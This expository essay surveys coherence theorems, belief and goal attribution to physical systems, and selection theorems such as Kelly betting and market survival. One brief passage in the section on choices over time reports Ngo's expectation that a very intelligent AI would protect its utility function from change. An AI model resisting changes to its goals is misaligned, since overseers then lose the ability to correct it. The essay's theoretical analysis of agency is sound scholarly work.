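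Inferring preferences from choices is harder than it looks. *Objects of revealed preference* (Schwarz 2019) gives the example of someone who takes an apple instead of a banana. They may prefer apples, but they may also have wanted to leave the banana for a friend, or to take whatever was on the left. If we describe the choice in enough detail to include everything a person might care about, such as the fact that it happened on a Monday afternoon in Paris, the same option will never come up twice. Economists usually solve this by assuming that people care only about which goods they get, which often misrepresents what people value.

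The person may also suspect that the apple is made of wax. In a Savage model, their act then leads to an apple in some states and a lump of wax in others, so we can't call it "taking the apple". Schwarz suggests a description that is true in every state, such as "taking the thing that looks like an apple". But suppose the person thinks there is a tiny chance that their arms have just become paralysed. They can't take anything in that state, and Schwarz doesn't know how to describe the act so that the description covers it. The model can leave out the agent's body only if the agent is certain that it works.

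An agent's physical condition also affects what it wants. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (2004) observes that an option's value depends on both the option and the state of the animal choosing it, which is clear in models but causes considerable difficulties in experiments. A bird tested on one pair of foods when hungry and on another pair when full may look inconsistent even though it chose sensibly both times.

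A defender can reply that the boundary between an agent and its environment is principled. The environment contains the things the agent can choose between, and the agent is the machinery that chooses. In Wentworth's market, for example, the distribution of wealth among the traders is part of the machinery, so it makes sense to leave it out of the market's options.

Studying an agent through hypothetical choices works well when the agent can't change its own internal state. It works less well for a bird, whose energy reserves affect which food it should choose and whose choice of food changes its reserves. Similarly, a student who drinks coffee before an exam or writes a reminder on their hand is choosing how well they will think and what they will remember. Even if we include "awake" and "reminded" in the outcomes, a representation theorem doesn't specify how being awake changes the student's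 later choices, or how much thought went into the ranking.

### One choice or many

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apply to an agent's preferences at a single moment. Ngo points out in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* that these preferences can change once the agent has received an outcome. Someone who has just won $1,000,000 will probably care less about other cash prizes. Coherence theorems also don't require an agent to keep the same utility function over time. Ngo expects a very intelligent AI to protect its utility function from large changes, because it could achieve more with the function it already has, but the axioms alone don't imply that it would.

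We can avoid this problem by treating the agent as making a single choice of policy, as Savage does. When we ranked the hungry bird's two-day plans this way, the cycle disappeared. But the bird follows only one plan, and we may not see all of it. If it finds food on the first day, we never learn where it would have gone on the second if it hadn't.

Longer plans quickly make this worse. If the bird could survive ten days without food and had to pick one of three sites each day, there would be $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ plans and about 1.7 billion pairs to compare. Including time in the options therefore means asking about even more choices that the bird will never face. If we consider one day at a time, we see more of its choices, but we leave out the memories and reserves that explain them.

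### What the objection refutes

None of this affects the proofs, and even the hungry bird has a utility function once we rank its plans. The objection also matters little when the theorems are used for deliberation. A person deciding what to want can suppose that they have only two options without believing it, so the imaginary offer doesn't have to change their beliefs about the world. Elliott also allows that the theorems may help explain some mental states in terms of others, such as beliefs and desires in terms of preferences.

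The objection shows that behaviour plus a representation theorem is not enough to reveal what a physical creature believes and wants. It also weakens the argument that selection will give agents transitive preferences because cycles are wasteful. The foraging models show that selection against waste can still favour a cycle among the items an observer sees. To describe the hungry bird as maximising its chance of survival, we had to start with predators, hunger and how long the feeding sites would stay open. We couldn't have found that description by offering the bird choices between sites.

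## Finding beliefs and goals in physical processes

Even if we had an agent's complete ranking of its options, and the ranking satisfied every axiom, we still wouldn't know what is inside the agent. A representation theorem would give us probabilities and utilities that reproduce the ranking, but different numbers, combined by a different rule, would reproduce it equally well.

### The same choices without probabilities

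The philosopher Lyle Zynda made this point in 2000 with an agent that has "believabilities" between 1 and 10 instead of probabilities between 0 and 1. If the usual representation gives an event the probability $p$, its believability is

$$b = 9p + 1$$

Suppose the cook thinks there is a 70% chance that the sixth egg is good. The believability that it is good is then 7.3, and the believability that it is rotten is 3.7. These add up to 11, but a certainty has a believability of 10, so believabilities do not follow the laws of probability.

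An agent with believabilities can still make the same choices as an expected utility maximiser. It subtracts 1 from each believability before using it as a weight:

$$W(f) = \sum_s \big(b(s) - 1\big)\,u(f(s)) = 9\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s))$$

| Act | Expected utility | Value with believabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Break it into the bowl | 7 | 63 |
| Break it into a saucer | 8.4 | 75.6 |
| Throw it away | 7.65 | 68.85 |

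By Savage's theorem, only one *probability* function fits the cook's preferences under the expected utility rule. The theorem doesn't rule out other kinds of number that, under other rules, fit the same preferences and the same act of reaching for the saucer.

One could reply that the two descriptions differ only as Celsius differs from Fahrenheit. That is fairly convincing for believabilities, which just stretch and shift the scale. It works less well for a function that Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, use:

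$$f(p) = \frac{1}{1-p} - 2$$

| Probability | Believability | $f(p)$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 7.75 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 9.1 | 8 |

In the first two columns, the step from the first row to the second is larger than the step from the second to the third. In the last column, the first step is only a third as large as the second. An agent could still make the cook's choices with these numbers if its rule first converted them back into probabilities.

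Zynda accepts that all such functions describe the same state of mind, and concludes that only the order of an agent's degrees of belief is real. Meacham and Weisberg object that we could then no longer say that someone considers one thing much more likely than another. You wouldn't hesitate to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien, but you would probably hesitate between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one, even if you thought one slightly more likely. The size of the difference in your degrees of belief helps to explain why you hesitate only in the second case.

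We could prefer ordinary probabilities because they give the simplest description, which is a respectable reason for choosing a scientific theory. But then the probabilities are a hypothesis about the agent that we have to compare with others, and the representation theorem doesn't prove it.

### From a representation to a mind

Meacham and Weisberg reject two common uses of representation theorems: to define degrees of belief and utilities, and to show that people ought to maximise expected utility.

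They object to the first by pointing out that we can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but that doesn't make it one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, an expected utility maximiser, suffers a blow to the head that gives him Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger, but still acts to keep her safe. Because his preferences haven't changed, the theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, which no longer match his beliefs and desires.

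Perhaps any real mind's beliefs and goals must match those that a representation theorem derives from its preferences, but this is an extra assumption. Meacham and Weisberg argue that it causes problems whether we treat it as a fact or as a definition.

If expected utility theory is meant to describe people, the evidence is against it. Many of us would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, although both trips save $10. The theory could still be approximately right, but other psychological theories approximate people's choices better. Restricting the claim to people who satisfy all the axioms doesn't help, because we know of no such people and so have no evidence about how their minds work.

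If we treat a representation theorem as a definition of "belief" and "utility", those words refer to the probability and utility functions that the theorem derives from a person's preferences. People whose preferences violate the axioms then have neither beliefs nor utilities. Everyone who has them maximises expected utility by definition, so advising anyone to do so is pointless.

The second use faces a difficulty because, as Buchak described, someone can satisfy the axioms without maximising what they really desire. Suppose Jones's beliefs and desires give drinking the whisky in front of him the highest expected utility, but he pours it down the sink. He still satisfies the axioms if all his choices match those of some puritan who maximises expected utility.

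The philosopher David Christensen has a good reply to part of this. He treats Savage's link between beliefs and bets as a requirement of rationality instead of a definition, so you *ought* to prefer betting on the event you consider more likely. Holmes's injury is then not a counterexample, because the injured Holmes is irrational. Christensen concludes that rational degrees of belief must be probabilities.

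Meacham and Weisberg answer that believabilities put events in the same order as probabilities, so they meet Christensen's requirement too. His argument shows at most that our judgements of which events are more likely must fit together, as the cook's had to. Meacham and Weisberg find this more obvious than the preference axioms used to derive it. Christensen's reply is also little help to someone studying an actual system, who can't tell from a requirement of rationality whether the system meets it.

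### Starting from behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described an "intentional stance", in which we treat a system as if it had beliefs and goals. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) offers a mathematical theory, inspired by this idea, of which beliefs and goals we could consistently attribute to a given physical process.

The process has a finite set of inputs, or sensor values, and a finite set of outputs, or actions. It produces an action and receives an input in each time step. Its behaviour may be random, so we describe it by the probabilities

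$$P(a_1, \dots, a_{n+1} \mid s_1, \dots, s_n)$$

for every length $n$, where the $a$'s are actions and the $s$'s are inputs. Each action can depend on earlier inputs but not on later ones. McGregor and colleagues call this description a transducer. It leaves out the machinery inside.

For example, suppose a toy detects whether a light is red or blue in each round, and shows the colour it detected in the previous round. Two internal states are enough, "last detected red" and "last detected blue". The toy starts in "last detected red", so it shows red in round one.

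To attribute beliefs and goals to the toy, we imagine an environment for it. A "teleo-environment" takes the toy's actions as inputs and sends back colours, along with a success signal that the toy can't see. The attributed goal is to maximise the probability that success happens *at least once*. The attributed belief is that the world works as the imagined environment does, even if the real world is quite different. Writing $\pi$ for the toy's behaviour and $\varepsilon$ for the teleo-environment, the attribution is permissible when

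$$P(\text{success} \mid \pi, \varepsilon) \;\geq\; P(\text{success} \mid \pi', \varepsilon) \quad \text{for every possible behaviour } \pi'$$

The table gives three permissible attributions for the toy. In the last two, only one round counts, and a hidden coin chooses it.

| What the toy believes | What the toy wants | Chance of success if it repeats the last colour | Chance if it always shows the other colour |
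| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colours are random. The game lasts until the toy fails to repeat the last colour. | To win the game, with an even chance in each round | 100% | 50% |
| The light keeps its colour 90% of the time. | To match the light in the round that counts | 90% | 10% |
| The light changes colour 90% of the time. | To differ from the light in the round that counts | 90% | 10% |

The last two rows attribute opposite beliefs and opposite goals, so they predict the same behaviour. We could rule out one of them if we knew how the toy expected the light to behave, but we can't do so from the toy's behaviour alone.

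McGregor and colleagues compare their result with the classic theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker, which start with a ranking of lotteries, acts or propositions. McGregor and colleagues start with behaviour instead, because behaviour reveals preferences only to someone who already knows the agent's beliefs. Starting with behaviour makes their attributions much less unique. In the classic theorems, fairly simple formulas, such as a change of zero and unit, connect the alternative representations. No such formula seems to connect the permissible attributions for the toy.

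The theory again relies on hypothetical tests, because it assumes we know how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. But these tests change only what the system senses, so they are easier to understand than the choice Elliott objected to, in which Karl can do nothing except dance or sing. Somebody still has to decide where the system ends and what counts as an input or an action.

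### Beliefs that change over time

If an attribution is permissible now, an updated version of it will be permissible at the next time step. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that the system must also assume it hasn't succeeded yet.

Suppose a system's goal is to succeed at least once in two rounds. It has a 90% chance of success in the first round and can't tell whether it succeeded. In the second round, action A will succeed if the first round did, and action B will succeed if the first round failed. The system should choose B, which raises its overall chance of reaching the goal to 100%, while A leaves it at 90%. It should therefore act as if the first round failed, even though ordinary updating would make it 90% confident that A will work.

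This picture can fail when memory is limited. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, describe a task in which a machine must give a start signal and then copy what it sees. If there are two colours to copy, a two-state machine has to use one of its states for the signal, so it can't copy both colours perfectly afterwards. They argue informally that the best two-state machine copies one colour and repeats the signal in place of the other.

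A rival machine could copy both colours almost perfectly by giving the signal only very rarely. It would usually fail in the first round, but when it got through, it would do better from then on than the machine that was best at the start. The best machine for the whole task therefore isn't the best for the updated task, so we can't say that it has the updated beliefs.

Limited memory can also make it best to act at random. For example, a driver might need to go straight at the first junction and turn at the second, but be unable to tell them apart or remember passing one. Always turning or always going straight would fail. Tossing a coin at each junction succeeds a quarter of the time, which is the best the driver can do.

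### Too many goals

Without such limits, McGregor and colleagues prove that a behaviour is the *only* optimal one for some teleo-environment exactly when it is deterministic. The first row of the toy's table shows why every deterministic behaviour qualifies. We can do the same for any deterministic machine by imagining a game that it loses forever if it ever deviates from its actual behaviour.

A toy that showed colours at random wouldn't qualify, because its chance of success would be an average over toys with fixed rules, and at least one of those must do as well as the average. The random toy could still tie for best. Every behaviour ties for best in an environment where success is impossible, so every system has at least a trivial goal.

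This is close to Shah's argument that any behaviour maximises some utility function. It is also a problem for detecting agents from behaviour alone. McGregor and colleagues doubt that it will often, if ever, be useful to say that a system believes it must act exactly as it does. But their theory has no way to rank attributions, and they suspect that a way to do so will involve limits on what the system can compute.

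In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) suggest a score that could help measure goal-directedness. One version compares choosing a policy at random with choosing a reward function at random and finding a near-optimal policy for it.

$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{random reward, near-optimal policy})}{P(\pi \mid \text{random policy})}$$

The robot from the earlier example can move between any of three rooms or stay where it is. If it collects a reward in each time step that depends on the room it enters, and the three rewards differ, the best policy is to go straight to the best room and stay there. Only three of the 27 policies have this form, one for each room. If we use exactly optimal policies, each of these three has a probability of 1/3 by the first method and 1/27 by the second, so its score is 9. The other 24 score 0. A robot that keeps circling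 the rooms has no goal by this measure, because we allowed rewards only for rooms, not for whole histories.

The score therefore depends on which goals we consider. It is also hard to calculate for large systems, so Xu and Rivera train classifiers to estimate it. In random decision problems with ten states, the most useful clue to whether a policy was optimal or random was whether it stayed in the same state.

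They also fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, using feedback on either one token of each text or every token. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations could largely distinguish the two kinds of model, even on a different set of problems. This shows that the type of feedback detectably affects a model's activations. It is weaker evidence about goals, because feedback on a single token is only loosely analogous to having a distant aim.

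### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions had different effects. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The paper uses the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe to argue that we should not look only at what a system actually does. The rock stops the water perfectly, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

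Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, with cheese on the left or the right. The mouse chooses a direction, but the floor is icy, and it may slide the opposite way. At first, it goes the way it chose 75% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Choosing right then gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

The experimenter can change the ice, the position of the cheese, or both:

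| Chance of going the chosen way | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if the mouse chooses right | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 90% | 70% | right |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | left |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | left |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | right |

If the mouse learns to make the best choice in each case, its choice depends on the consequences. Further tests can show what it wants. Suppose the experimenter changes the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

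This test replaces hypothetical menus with hypothetical changes to the environment. Some of these changes can be made in real experiments. The mouse can repeat the task many times under each set of conditions and learn what has changed, and such experiments are easy to run in a software simulation. They would be much harder to run on Karl, especially if they involved something like his career.

The method also needs a lot of information at the start. A researcher has to choose the variables, know how to measure and change them, and make sure the agent can find out about each change. To prove that their procedure identifies every decision and goal correctly, Kenton and colleagues assume that agents respond to every change by maximising expected utility.

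### Moving towards a target

Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, assumes even less. In his 2020 definition, as quoted by Kenton and colleagues, an optimising system is a part of the universe that "moves predictably towards a small ...". For example, a heated room might settle between 19 and 21 degrees whether it starts at 5 or at 30, and return to that range after someone opens a window.

To apply this definition, we need a set of possible configurations and some idea of what makes a target small, but we don't need preferences, beliefs or a list of actions. This definition involves hypothetical tests too, since we have to know where the system would go from other starting points. But we can work this out from the laws of physics, without offering the system a choice.

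As Kenton and colleagues object, the definition doesn't specify which part of an optimising system is the agent and which is its environment. Flint also suggests looking for parts that can redirect the system towards a different target. In the heated room, turning the thermostat's dial would redirect the system, but so would moving the thermostat closer to the radiator. Kenton and colleagues point out that changing almost any part of a system affects where it ends up.

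### A thermostat and a falling ball

A thermostat passes some of these tests. McGregor and colleagues say it behaves as if it were an agent but leave open whether it is a "true" one. Their theorem also covers a falling ball if we treat gusts of wind as its inputs and its position as its output. If the gusts determine the ball's path, there is a game in which only this path is optimal.

A thermostat and the room it heats form an optimising system under Flint's definition. A ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl seems to qualify too, because it ends up in the same place from many starting points. Whether a ball falling onto flat ground qualifies depends on how we describe it. Its height always ends at zero, but it can land in as many places as we can drop it from.

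The causal test excludes the ball, which would fall in the same way whatever its landing caused. It also excludes the thermostat, because an existing thermostat would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They say the same about most programs trained by reinforcement learning. Once training ends and the policy is fixed, the program usually won't adapt to a change in what its actions do, but retraining it would produce a different policy.

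## Selection theorems: what survival and growth favour

Kenton and colleagues could count a thermostat as an agent only by including the process that created it. In *Selection Theorems* (2021), Wentworth proposes a research programme to study such processes directly by finding selection theorems. He defines these as results about which "type signatures" of agents such a process will favour.

The term "type signature" comes from programming, where it means the kind of input a function takes and the kind of output it returns. "Add 1" and "multiply by 2" have the same type signature, because both turn a number into a number. Wentworth breaks an agent's type signature into three questions. The last column gives the answers he finds in coherence theorems.

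| Question | What it asks | Answer in coherence theorems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Representation | What are the agent's main parts, and what kind of mathematical object is each one? | A utility function and a probability distribution |
| Interfaces | What goes into and comes out of each part? | Observations go in, actions come out, and both functions apply to the outcomes of bets |
| Embedding | How do these parts relate to the physical system? | The system behaves as if it contained them |

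*Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022) illustrates the idea with cleaning robots. One robot's world model is just its current camera image, so if you hold a photograph of another room up to the camera, the robot acts as if it were there. Another robot outputs its decisions as sentences, so it says "pick up mop" instead of picking up the mop. An engineer would scrap both designs. But a world model made of pixels would work well for playing Pac-Man, where the screen shows everything the player needs to know, so the best type signature depends on the environment.

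Wentworth counts coherence results as early selection theorems because a process that discards losers should discard dominated strategies. He summarises them as showing that every undominated strategy maximises expected utility, which is the claim Thornley disputes. In *Some Existing Selection Theorems* (2021), he criticises them because they tend to assume a resource like money and an agent with no internal state, and because they define utility only over outcomes the agent can bet on. This excludes a parent's desire for a child to be happy, for example, because nobody can look inside the child's mind to settle the bet.

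### A bacterium and a market

Wentworth tests these ideas on E. coli and on financial markets. In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he describes how the bacterium finds sugar. Its measurements are very noisy, so it tracks the concentration over time. The cell keeps swimming if the concentration is rising, and otherwise stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction.

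Biologists describe a cell as gathering information and pursuing food, but their detailed models contain only chemical reactions. Wentworth wants a way to derive the cell's goal and world model from those reactions. In the comments on *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), he adds that the answer has to explain in what sense an E. coli approximates an expected utility maximiser and a rock doesn't. Shah's trick of assigning a utility of 1 to whatever a system does can't explain this difference, because it works equally well for both.

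The other test case is the financial market, which Wentworth had already modelled as a committee. In the interview, he imagines traders who together hold 100 Apple shares and 100 Google shares, and later hold 150 of each. They might then swap the shares one for one or two for one, depending on which traders got rich in the meantime.

### From dominated to selected against

*Agency and Coherence* describes a population of replicators with random reflexes. Some keep changing situation A into B, B into C, and C back into A, while others change A into B and stop. If B is good for reproduction, the replicators that stop there will leave more copies.

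This story needs five conditions:

- variation, so that some replicators go in circles and others don't
- retention, so that copies have the same reflexes as the original
- a loss that matters, so that going in circles means fewer copies
- a better rival that is actually present
- enough time for the difference to add up

Variation fails if every bank uses the same faulty risk model, because losses don't move business to a bank with a better one. Retention fails if each new replicator gets its reflexes at random, because the success of one generation has no effect on the next. Genes provide retention in biology. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, find no good counterpart to genetic transmission in markets, where selection moves wealth from some traders to others. If a successful trader's heirs follow a different rule, selection has to start again.

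A loss may also be too small to matter. The traveller who pays three euros to swap tickets in a circle will probably not have fewer children as a result. Or avoiding a loss may put an agent at a greater disadvantage than accepting it. A commenter on *Agency and Coherence* compares a careful agent that takes one unit of time per step with a hasty one that takes 0.99 units but makes a mistake in 1% of its steps. If a single mistake loses the race, the hasty agent wins a 68-step race with probability $0.99^{68} \approx 0.505$, and the careful agent has the advantage only in longer races.

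A better strategy may be possible but never appear in the population. In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, Wentworth points out that natural selection can't reach a design, however good, if everything close to it has low fitness. Suppose two mutations together would stop a replicator from going in circles, but either one alone would kill it. If each occurs independently in one copy in a million, only one copy in a trillion will have both.

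Even when the other conditions hold, selection can be slow. If replicators that go in circles leave 1% fewer copies than their rivals, they take about 900 generations to fall from 99% of the population to 1%. With a disadvantage of 0.01%, they take about 92,000, and the environment may change before then. Selection speeds up once some agents learn to exploit others. *Agency and Coherence* points out that exploiters look for victims, whereas traps in a lifeless environment arise only by accident.

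### The Kelly criterion

*Some Existing Selection Theorems* singles out the Kelly criterion as a result that is specifically about selection. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published it in 1956. Imagine a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and a bookmaker who offers even odds, so a bettor either gains or loses an amount equal to the stake. If the bettor always stakes a fraction $q$ of their wealth on heads, then after $W$ wins and $L$ losses

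$$\text{wealth} = \text{starting wealth} \times (1+q)^W (1-q)^L$$

Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. In the long run 60% of the bets win, so the average change in log wealth per bet approaches

$$G(q) = 0.6 \ln(1+q) + 0.4 \ln(1-q)$$

This is highest when $0.6/(1+q) = 0.4/(1-q)$, which gives $q = 0.2$. The bettor should stake 20% of their wealth each time, which makes their log wealth grow by about 0.020 per bet. The table shows what happens to someone who starts with $25 and bets 300 times.

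| Share of wealth staked | Expected log growth per bet | Mean final wealth | Median final wealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.015 | $9,500 | $2,280 |
| 20% | 0.020 | $3.2 million | $10,504 |
| 40% | −0.002 | $270 billion | $12 |
| 100% | minus infinity | $14 trillion trillion | $0 |

Staking everything gives by far the highest expected wealth. But all of that expectation comes from the case where the bettor wins 300 times in a row, which has a probability below 1 in $10^{66}$. In every other case the bettor is broke.

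Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, let 61 people play this game for half an hour with $25 of real money and a maximum payout of $250. Most were students of economics and finance or young finance professionals. They knew the odds, but 28% went bust and 18 players staked everything on a single flip. Simulated players who always staked between 10% and 20% of their money reached the maximum about 95% of the time, while only 21% of the real players did. The real players hadn't been selected for this skill, so their results don't count against the theorem, but they do show that we can't expect even well-informed people to bet this way without such selection.

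Someone who values every extra dollar equally maximises expected utility by staking everything on each favourable bet. Their preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so a coherence argument gives them no reason to change. But if they keep betting this way, they will go broke with probability one. Selection can therefore remove a perfectly coherent agent, and it can also favour cyclic choices among feeding sites.

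The bettors who always stake 20% end up richer than those who always stake any other fraction, with a probability that approaches one as the number of bets grows. After a very long time, they will own almost all the money. A 20% stake maximises expected log wealth, so these winners bet as if they valued the logarithm of their wealth. They might actually want the money for a hospital or a yacht, or they might be following a rule they read on a card. The theorem describes how the winners bet, but it isn't a reason for anyone to value log wealth.

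It also rewards accurate beliefs. *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (2023) gives the growth rate of a bettor who follows Kelly's rule as the difference between two errors, the bookmaker's and the bettor's own. The size of an error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a set of probabilities $q_s$ is from the true probabilities $p_s$:

$$D = \sum_s p_s \ln \frac{p_s}{q_s}$$

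The bookmaker's even odds imply a 50% chance of heads, an error of 0.0201. A bettor who knows the true chance has no error, so their log wealth grows by 0.0201 per bet. A bettor who thinks the chance is 70% stakes 40% of their wealth. Their error is 0.0226, so their log wealth falls by about 0.002 per bet, even though they are right that heads is more likely.

Kelly's result needs a long series of independent bets and a bettor who can reinvest their winnings. After a single bet, someone who stakes 40% of their money has a 60% chance of being ahead of someone who stakes 20%. That chance falls to 38% after ten bets, about 13% after a hundred and about 3% after three hundred. If nobody could stake more than a dollar at a time, gains would add up instead of multiplying, and logarithms would lose their special role.

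### Seeds and dormant cells

Populations also grow by multiplication, so biologists use the same mathematics. *Non-genetic variability* (Levien, Min and colleagues, 2020) defines bet-hedging as accepting a lower arithmetic mean fitness in exchange for a higher geometric mean. The geometric mean is the constant growth factor that would give the same long-run growth.

Consider a desert plant that lives for one year. A seed that germinates produces five new seeds in a wet year and none in a dry year, while a seed that stays dormant survives until the next year. Wet and dry years are equally likely.

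| Seeds that germinate | Growth factor, wet year | Growth factor, dry year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3/8 | 2.5 | 0.625 | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| 3/4 | 4 | 0.25 | 2.13 | 1 |
| All | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |

A plant whose seeds all germinate has the most offspring on average, but its line ends in the first dry year. If 3/8 of the seeds germinate each year, the population grows by a factor of about 87 over ten wet and ten dry years. Levien and colleagues describe a study of desert plants by Venable, who found in 22 years of data from Arizona that species whose success varied more from year to year had a smaller fraction of seeds germinate.

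Bacteria hedge against antibiotics. In the 1940s, J. W. Bigger treated Staphylococcus with penicillin and found that about one cell in a million survived. Balaban and colleagues later followed individual E. coli cells and showed that the survivors had switched at random into a slow-growing state before the drug arrived. A population with some of these cells grows more slowly when no drug is present, but recovers after a dose that would otherwise destroy it.

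In both cases, it is hard to say who is hedging, because no individual seed or bacterium splits its resources between dormancy and growth. The strategy belongs to the lineage, since selection acts on a tendency to produce some dormant and some growing individuals. Someone looking for the bacterium's utility function would therefore need to study the lineage rather than a single cell.

Biologists also have to check that selection produced the variation. Levien and colleagues note that E. coli in the laboratory differ only slightly in growth rate, which may be an unavoidable result of randomness inside cells. Selection also does not always make a lineage safer. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (2020) defends the log criterion, but cites work by Libby and Ratcliff in which selection favours hedging strategies that ultimately increase the risk of extinction.

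### Which traders survive?

Economists used selection arguments long before Wentworth. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists could treat firms as maximising profits because firms that behaved otherwise would lose resources. Tjalling Koopmans replied that if selection is the reason for believing this, economists should start from selection, which leads to profit maximisation only in certain circumstances. Blume and Easley describe a model by Dutta and Radner that supports Koopmans. In the model, firms that maximise their expected discounted dividends almost surely fail in finite time, while firms that follow some other rules have a chance of surviving indefinitely.

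Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, worked out which traders survive in a market. They assume that traders live forever and maximise expected utility, that total resources are bounded, and that the market is complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible future. A trader's fate then depends on patience and accuracy. Patience is measured by a discount factor $\beta$, the weight the trader gives to next period's utility compared with this period's. If the same probabilities apply independently in every period, each trader has a survival index:

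$$\text{index} = \ln \beta - D$$

Here $D$ is the error in the trader's beliefs, the same divergence as in the Kelly game. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market ends up with almost nothing. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening in each period:

| Trader's belief | Discount factor | Survival index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.95 | −0.051 |
| 50% | 0.95 | −0.071 |
| 50% | 0.98 | −0.040 |

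If only the first two traders are present, the accurate one takes over. But the third trader outlasts both, because patience makes up for the mistaken belief. Prices then settle at the wrong probability of 50%.

In this model, a trader's attitude to risk doesn't affect whether they survive. Traders sell claims on futures they consider unlikely and buy claims on futures they consider likely. Among equally patient traders, the one with the most accurate beliefs will have assigned the highest probability to the future that happens, and so will own nearly everything in it. The model excludes traders who value every dollar equally, because it assumes that extra consumption matters more and more as a trader approaches having nothing.

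This seems to contradict Kelly, whose result favours traders who maximise expected log wealth. The difference is in how traders save. According to *A Numerical Study on the Evolution of Portfolio Rules*, Blume and Easley had earlier shown that the log rule is fittest if everyone saves at the same rate. When traders choose their own saving rates, someone whose investments grow more slowly can keep up by saving more. So unless saving rates are equal, we can't expect long-run winners to look as if they value log wealth.

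We can also use these results to estimate how long selection takes. Suppose two equally patient traders with logarithmic utility start with equal wealth. One correctly believes that the event has a 60% chance, and the other believes 50%. Each time the event happens, the ratio of the accurate trader's wealth to the other's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each time it doesn't, by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. These are the same factors as for a Kelly bettor. The accurate trader typically needs about 230 periods to own 99% of the wealth. If the other trader believes the chance is 59% instead, it takes about 22,000 periods.

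The same calculation describes a Bayesian who starts undecided between 60% and 50% and updates after each observation. The traders' shares of wealth change exactly as the Bayesian's probabilities would, and the market price equals the Bayesian's prediction. The market therefore behaves as if it were learning, although neither trader changes their mind.

The results can fail if the market is incomplete. Blume and Easley give an example in which two traders save by buying the same asset. One knows that it will double their money, while the other wrongly expects it to triple and so saves more. The informed trader has no way to bet against this mistake, and by the eleventh period holds less than 2% of the pair's wealth. Attitudes to risk can matter again if total resources grow without limit.

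Every trader in the main model maximises expected utility from the start, so the model can't explain why anyone would do so. Condie studied a competitive market that also contained traders who violate Savage's axioms by considering several sets of probabilities and judging each portfolio by the worst of them. When the economy's total resources varied, these traders vanished if the market included expected utility maximisers with accurate beliefs and the true probabilities lay well inside the range these traders considered. When total resources were constant, they could survive by taking no risks.

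### How much does selection explain?

Shah, who argued that coherence doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour, has given Wentworth's programme qualified support. He thinks coherence arguments need an extra assumption, such as a resource that the agent doesn't value for its own sake, and that selection theorems might rest on assumptions that real systems are likely to meet. He is more excited about studying the particular ways people might develop advanced AI. The market results support his caution, since changing one assumption about saving changed which traders win.

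In a review posted below *Selection Theorems*, a reader objects that selection doesn't always produce agents. A language model trained only to predict text comes from an optimisation process, but it may have no goals. The reviewer would therefore replace "agent" with "artefact" and ask what an optimisation process tends to produce. This would avoid assuming that the product is an agent. However, the reviewer's examples of artefacts range from the human brain to a numerical estimate of the square root of 2, and we would learn little about goals from a theorem that covered all of them.

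Readers have also complained that few new theorems followed. LessWrong's *Selection Theorems* page, which collects posts on the subject, lists 20, with none between March 2023 and December 2024. Many of them explain or discuss existing results. The page covers only one forum, and researchers elsewhere have since proved theorems of this kind, including those in Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026). Still, the best-developed examples, Kelly's and Blume and Easley's, are older than the programme.

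The hardest question is whether selection explains what agents want or only what they do. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* points out that selection favoured fear, play and friendship because they helped mammals to reproduce, but mammals seem to value them for their own sake. The essay concludes that real agents have many values that influence them in different situations, not a single fixed utility function. One commenter replies that such agents will still tend to remove the conflicts they notice among their values, without becoming utility maximisers overall. Another warns that they could build a machine that is a utility maximiser.

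In the Kelly game, as long as the coin has a 60% chance of heads, selection does not separate a bettor who understands the odds from one who follows a card that reads "stake a fifth", because both make the same bets. If the chance rises to 70%, the best stake becomes 40%, which gives a growth rate of 0.082 per bet, while staking a fifth gives only 0.061. An environment in which the odds keep changing therefore favours bettors who can track them.

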